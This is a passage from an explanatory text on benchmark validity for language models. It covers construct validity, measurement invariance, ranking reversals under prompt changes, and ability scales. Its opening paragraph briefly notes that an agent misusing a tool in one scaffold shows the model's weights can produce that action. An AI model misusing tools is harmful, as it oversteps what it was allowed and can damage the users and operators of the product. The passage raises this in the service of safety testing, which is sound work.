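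Findings of unsafe behavior generalize to other products somewhat better than findings of safe behavior. If an agent misuses a tool in one scaffold, the model's weights can produce that action, so anyone building another product on the same weights has a reason to test for it. Measuring how often it happens in that product requires a test with the product's own tools, system prompt and safeguards.

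## When equal scores mean different things

An ability score, like a refusal rate, describes a model in a particular interface. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the base model Mistral-Nemo-Base averaged 24% on six four-option tests, where a program picking letters at random would average 25%. The program has no knowledge of the subjects, while the base model may have scored low only because it couldn't handle the format. Whether nearly equal scores mean nearly equal ability depends on what the test measures in each system.

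### Evidence that a test measures an ability

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. No single experiment establishes construct validity, so researchers build a case for it from several kinds of evidence.

Content validity requires a test's items to represent every important part of the ability being measured. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME's problem writers choose numbers that contestants can handle without a calculator. A high AIME score is therefore poor evidence that a model can calculate with large numbers.

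A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. But if MATH scores correlated just as strongly with scores on history trivia, there would be no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability, only of a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

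Predictive validity is how well a test's scores predict results outside the test. A programming benchmark has it if models with higher scores later complete more of the repairs a company gives them.

Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence that they measure the same ability when they share an interface. Two mathematics benchmarks that both require a letter as the answer could agree partly because some models are better at picking letters. A stronger check would test mathematics and history through the same two interfaces. If the mathematics scores measure mathematics, they should agree more closely with each other across interfaces than with history scores from the same interface.

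Benchmark developers often collect little of this evidence. Of the 445 conference articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on items that were simply easy to obtain, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

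The reviewers found some evidence of validity in 53.4% of the articles, but their standard was lenient. They counted an article even if its authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, so it may not describe the newest agent benchmarks well.

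In their review, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of word problems, to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they see less support for claims about logical reasoning in general. GSM8K's developers wrote new problems and had people check them. They attribute the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but a single score can't separate the two. The problems also require arithmetic, for which the developers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer models to answer with a mathematical expression that the grader evaluates, so that having a calculator wouldn't affect the score.

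### Measurement invariance

A test can be valid for one type of model and misleading for another. Let *θ* be a model's ability, *g* its type, and *Xᵢ* its result on item *i*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The item is invariant if

E(*Xᵢ* | *θ*, *g*) = E(*Xᵢ* | *θ*)

for every level of ability and every type. In other words, once the ability is known, learning that the model is a base model or a reasoning model should not change the expected result. A 1993 definition by Meredith, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) adopt in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, requires the whole distribution of results to be the same. For a single right-or-wrong item, the two conditions are equivalent.

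Base and tuned models can have different average scores without violating invariance, because one group may be more able. Invariance fails if, for example, a base model and a tuned model have equal knowledge of physics, but the base model has a 40% chance of choosing the right letter on the technetium question and the tuned model has a 70% chance. The same question might be invariant in another format.

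### Two pairs of systems that score 60%

Suppose a benchmark has 50 recall items and 50 items that require several steps of reasoning. A company is choosing between two systems for work that is 80% multi-step.

| System | Recall items solved | Multi-step items solved | Benchmark score | Expected success in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% | 42% |
| B | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 60% | 66% |

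The last column weights each success rate by its share of the work:

A: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.42

B: 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.66.

The systems tie only because the benchmark has equal numbers of each kind of item. If the work were 80% recall, A would lead by 78% to 54%. The forecast assumes that the company's tasks are like the benchmark's items of the same kind. With only 50 items of each kind, the 24-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so B is clearly ahead, but by an uncertain amount.

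If *θ* stands for overall ability, A and B have the same *θ*, but A has a 90% chance of answering a recall item correctly and B has a 50% chance, so invariance fails. If the evaluator instead measures recall and multi-step reasoning as two abilities, the items may be fine. An apparent failure of invariance can therefore mean that a test is unfair to some models, or that it measures more than one ability.

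MMLU has a similar problem. Sühr and colleagues count 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over all questions, a 6-point gain in law therefore more than offsets a 30-point loss in chemistry.

The second pair differs in reliability, like the earlier pair of models with equal pass@1. System C always solves the same 60% of tasks, while D has a 0.6 probability of solving any task, independently on each attempt. With three attempts per task, they compare as follows:

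| Result over three attempts | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Success every time | 60% | 0.6³ = 21.6% |
| Success at least twice | 60% | 64.8% |
| Success at least once | 60% | 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% |

D is much better if good tests can identify a successful attempt. If no one can tell which attempt succeeded, taking the majority answer raises D's success rate only to about 65%, assuming wrong answers never outvote right ones. C is better for unattended work, especially if its users can learn which tasks it solves.

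An evaluator can't distinguish these systems from one run but can from two. C's results would be the same on every task, while D's would match on about 52% of tasks (0.6² + 0.4²). Both would still average 60%, so the evaluator has to keep the result of every task in every run.

### How to test for invariance

The usual method in psychology starts with a simple model of each item:

*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢθ* + *εᵢ*.

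Here *αᵢ* is the item's baseline, *λᵢ* (its loading) is how strongly the result depends on the ability, and *εᵢ* is noise. Researchers estimate the baseline and loading separately for each group and check whether they differ. Equal loadings mean the item tracks the ability equally strongly in both groups. Comparing the groups' averages also requires equal baselines.

For right-or-wrong items, a version of the logistic formula from the analysis of agents is more suitable:

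P(*Xᵢ* = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* + *bᵢ* + *δᵢg*))),

where *bᵢ* is the item's easiness and *δᵢg* is any extra advantage that group *g* has on it. Under invariance, every *δᵢg* is zero. A value of −1 would reduce a 50% chance of success to 27%.

Both versions require many models. With ten base models and ten tuned ones, each item yields ten results per group. If about half of them are right, the difference between the groups' success rates has a standard error of about 22 points, so only a gap of about 44 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. More items give a better estimate of each model's ability, but each new item also has its own baseline and loading to estimate. Testing 1,000 fair items at the usual 5% level would also flag about 50 of them by chance.

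Large collections of models are less useful than they seem. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a few pretrained ones, so they aren't independent test takers. It is also unclear which population of models a sample should represent.

Some researchers avoid the shortage by treating repeated responses from one model as a population. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a personality test 100 times. Open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variance in people's answers to an item about inventiveness, but only 6% of the variance in GPT-4's answers. This gap is a reason to distrust the item as a measure of GPT-4's personality, but it compares differences between people with random variation within a single model.

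In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire in the role of particular people, based on demographic details. Depending on the pair of models, 16 to 22 of the items had significantly different loadings. The result concerns personality rather than ability, but it shows that items can work differently even among models that all answer in conversation.

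A statistical test can also miss the effect that matters most here. If a format makes every item harder for base models by the same amount, their results look exactly like those of less able models. To tell whether the format or lower ability explains the scores, a researcher needs some items known to be fair to both groups, or an experiment. Experiments are easier with models than with people, because a researcher can test the same weights in two formats, or give every model the same practice, without the first test affecting the second.

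### Can invariance be assumed between differently tuned models?

In an argument first published in July 2025, Sühr and colleagues say that nobody can assume an MMLU score means the same thing for every model, because developers tune their models by different amounts on different data. Fine-tuning a model on legal questions would raise its score, but it would be absurd to conclude that the model had become generally more intelligent. In another model, the same increase could mean broader ability.

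The argument shows that invariance needs evidence, but not that failures of invariance are large enough to change most comparisons. Sühr and colleagues concede that rankings remain useful for choosing between methods and tracking progress. In their best example, researchers rebuilt well-known image recognition test sets and found that accuracies changed but the order of the models mostly stayed the same.

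However, they add that such rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data. Leading language models have trained on different data, and differences in task familiarity make their rankings agree less across benchmarks.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how much this might matter in practice. They used item-by-item results from thousands of models in five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). After adjusting for several dimensions of ability, they looked for items on which some families still did better than expected. They then rescored models on the half of the items with the smallest family differences, keeping the original balance of subjects and difficulty. To avoid circular results, they chose the items using models from one set of owners and rescored models from another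 set.

The overall rankings barely changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 to 0.95, but close comparisons were much less stable. The table shows how often the order reversed for pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Items with small family differences | Random items, same number |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
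| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

When models from different families score less than a point apart on MMLU-Pro, the higher score is almost no evidence of which model would lead on the items that depend less on family. On WinoGrande, near-ties reversed just as often when the items were chosen at random, so family differences don't explain those reversals.

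The selected items aren't necessarily fairer, because an item that favours one family may reflect a real strength that the adjustment missed. No family had a consistent advantage across the benchmarks. On the four benchmarks with a clear effect, the selected items also reversed near-ties within a family about 10 points more often than random items did. Zheng and Yang compared families rather than base and tuned models, which differ in task familiarity and so could show larger failures.

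### When the interface changes the winner

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, varied the prompt while keeping the models and questions fixed. They used the 2,365 four-option questions of ARC-Easy, with four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the options. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without worked examples but trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance.

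Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Across four benchmarks, Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons, and averaging produced a single winner in 15 of them. Most of the reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B. Its drop on ARC disappeared when the examples were presented as earlier conversation turns instead of as part of the question, so the result reflects that prompt format more than the model's grasp of science.

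For such choices, they average over a setting, such as the order of the options, if the reported result doesn't name it and any version would do as well as another. If the result names the setting, as in "two-shot accuracy", they report each version separately. They also report separately when in doubt, because averaging results that disagree can produce a false winner, whereas separating results that agree only makes the comparison less precise. By this rule, scores at different reasoning budgets need separate reports, since a change of budget can also reverse a ranking.

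*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) finds that how much instruction tuning helps on mathematics tests depends strongly on the model's size and on whether the prompt contains worked examples, so both can affect the choice between a base and a tuned model.

### Estimating abilities from patterns of scores

If no single benchmark is a clean measure, combining many might be better. Latent factor analysis assumes that a few hidden abilities produce the scores on many tests:

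*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *x* is a model's list of scores, *f* its abilities, *L* a table of how strongly each test depends on each ability, and *e* the errors specific to each test. The method is used to find abilities that explain the correlations between tests, so it checks convergent and discriminant validity together.

In a study released in February 2026, Kearns applied it to 4,395 models and 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, including tracking shuffled objects, detecting sarcasm and working out who is lying. Scores on the different tasks had an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for model size. Much of what the tasks have in common therefore correlates with size, which makes separate abilities hard to find.

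A standard analysis produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance and rose with the number of parameters. Kearns regards this factor as largely a stand-in for model size, and proposes a method that includes size explicitly and allows scores to follow an S-shaped curve. This method produced three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns links them roughly to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and an intuition for meaning, and to keeping track of many steps.

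The evidence that size had hidden these abilities is weak, though. A version of the method with the S-shaped curve but no information about size produced almost the same three factors, so the change of curve seems to explain the split. Kearns also tested whether the new method could predict the scores of the best models on a task left out of the analysis. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method and 3.56 for size alone. The improvement over the earlier method was not statistically significant.

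Every score came from the lettered format, so a weakness that affects all 19 tasks, such as difficulty matching letters to options, would look like low ability. The error term can account only for the peculiarities of individual tasks. The factors also can't show what a model could do with written reasoning or tools.

Researchers could address this by running the same models through several interfaces and estimating the interface's effect separately, as item response analyses of agents do for scaffolds. The estimated abilities would still depend on which models and tests the researchers included.

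### Rating the demands of each item

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, start from the items instead. They wrote 18 scales for rating an item's demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

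To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the items on which no other demand is higher and fit another logistic curve,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(*k*(*d* − *a*))),

where *d* is the item's level, *k* is the steepness of the curve and *a* is the ability, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, for example. It averaged 62% on the relevant items, according to the 2025 preprint of the study. Repeating the hardest items many times would push that average below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change it either.

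The ratings also help explain why a model can score very differently on benchmarks with similar labels. One 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, although all three supposedly test reasoning. GPQA requires a lot of scientific knowledge, and hard OlymMATH requires much more reasoning than GSM8K. Separate ability estimates would show how systems A and B differ despite their equal scores of 60%. C and D could still have identical curves, because each point on a curve is an average over items.

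The ratings can predict whether a model will solve a particular item. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.84 at separating successes from failures on familiar benchmarks and 0.75 on entirely new ones. The drop was mainly in reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to gaps in the range of items and a shortage of very hard ones. Predictions from the ratings still held up better on new benchmarks than those of a language model fine-tuned for the purpose.

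The scales describe what an item demands but mostly leave out the interface. One extra rating records how easy an item is to guess, which covers the number of answer options. But the technetium question would have the same ratings for scientific knowledge and arithmetic whether or not the model had a search engine and a calculator. With those tools, the model could succeed on items well above its own ability, and the ability estimated from its curve would include the tools' contribution.

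Base models have the opposite problem. The preprint reports that two of them, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, often repeated the prompt instead of answering. Their very low ability estimates therefore reflect both a lack of knowledge and a failure to respond to the test's format. A model's estimate depends on how the evaluator ran it, though not on other models. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the scales to agents, for which the current collection has few suitable tasks.

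### Matching the evidence to the claim

How much of this evidence an evaluator needs depends on the conclusion, as Lin (2026) explains for psychologists in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. A researcher who uses a model to sort survey answers mainly has to show that it sorts them accurately. One who claims that the model has a stable trait must also show that the test is reliable, agrees with related tests and differs from unrelated ones. Lin also says that a study comparing several models, versions or sets of prompts may have to establish invariance before treating a difference in scores as a difference in the trait.

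The table applies the same principle to benchmark scores.

| Intended claim | Comparison required | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Latent ability: "X reasons better than Y" | Several tests of reasoning and some of other abilities, each through at least two interfaces, with a check that items work alike for both types of model | The definition of the ability, how the items cover it, results by item type and interface, and the number of independent models behind any invariance test |
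| Model comparison: "X beats Y on this benchmark" | The same items and grader, with separate results for each named prompt setting, reasoning budget, set of tools or scaffold, and enough reruns to measure chance | Model versions, exact settings, unfinished responses, uncertainty in the difference, and whether the order holds on other selections of items |
| Deployed performance: "X will complete 66% of our tasks" | The whole system, with its real tools and safeguards, on a sample of the intended work in its real proportions | The mix of tasks, success by type of task, number of attempts, who or what selects the final result, cost, and date of the test |
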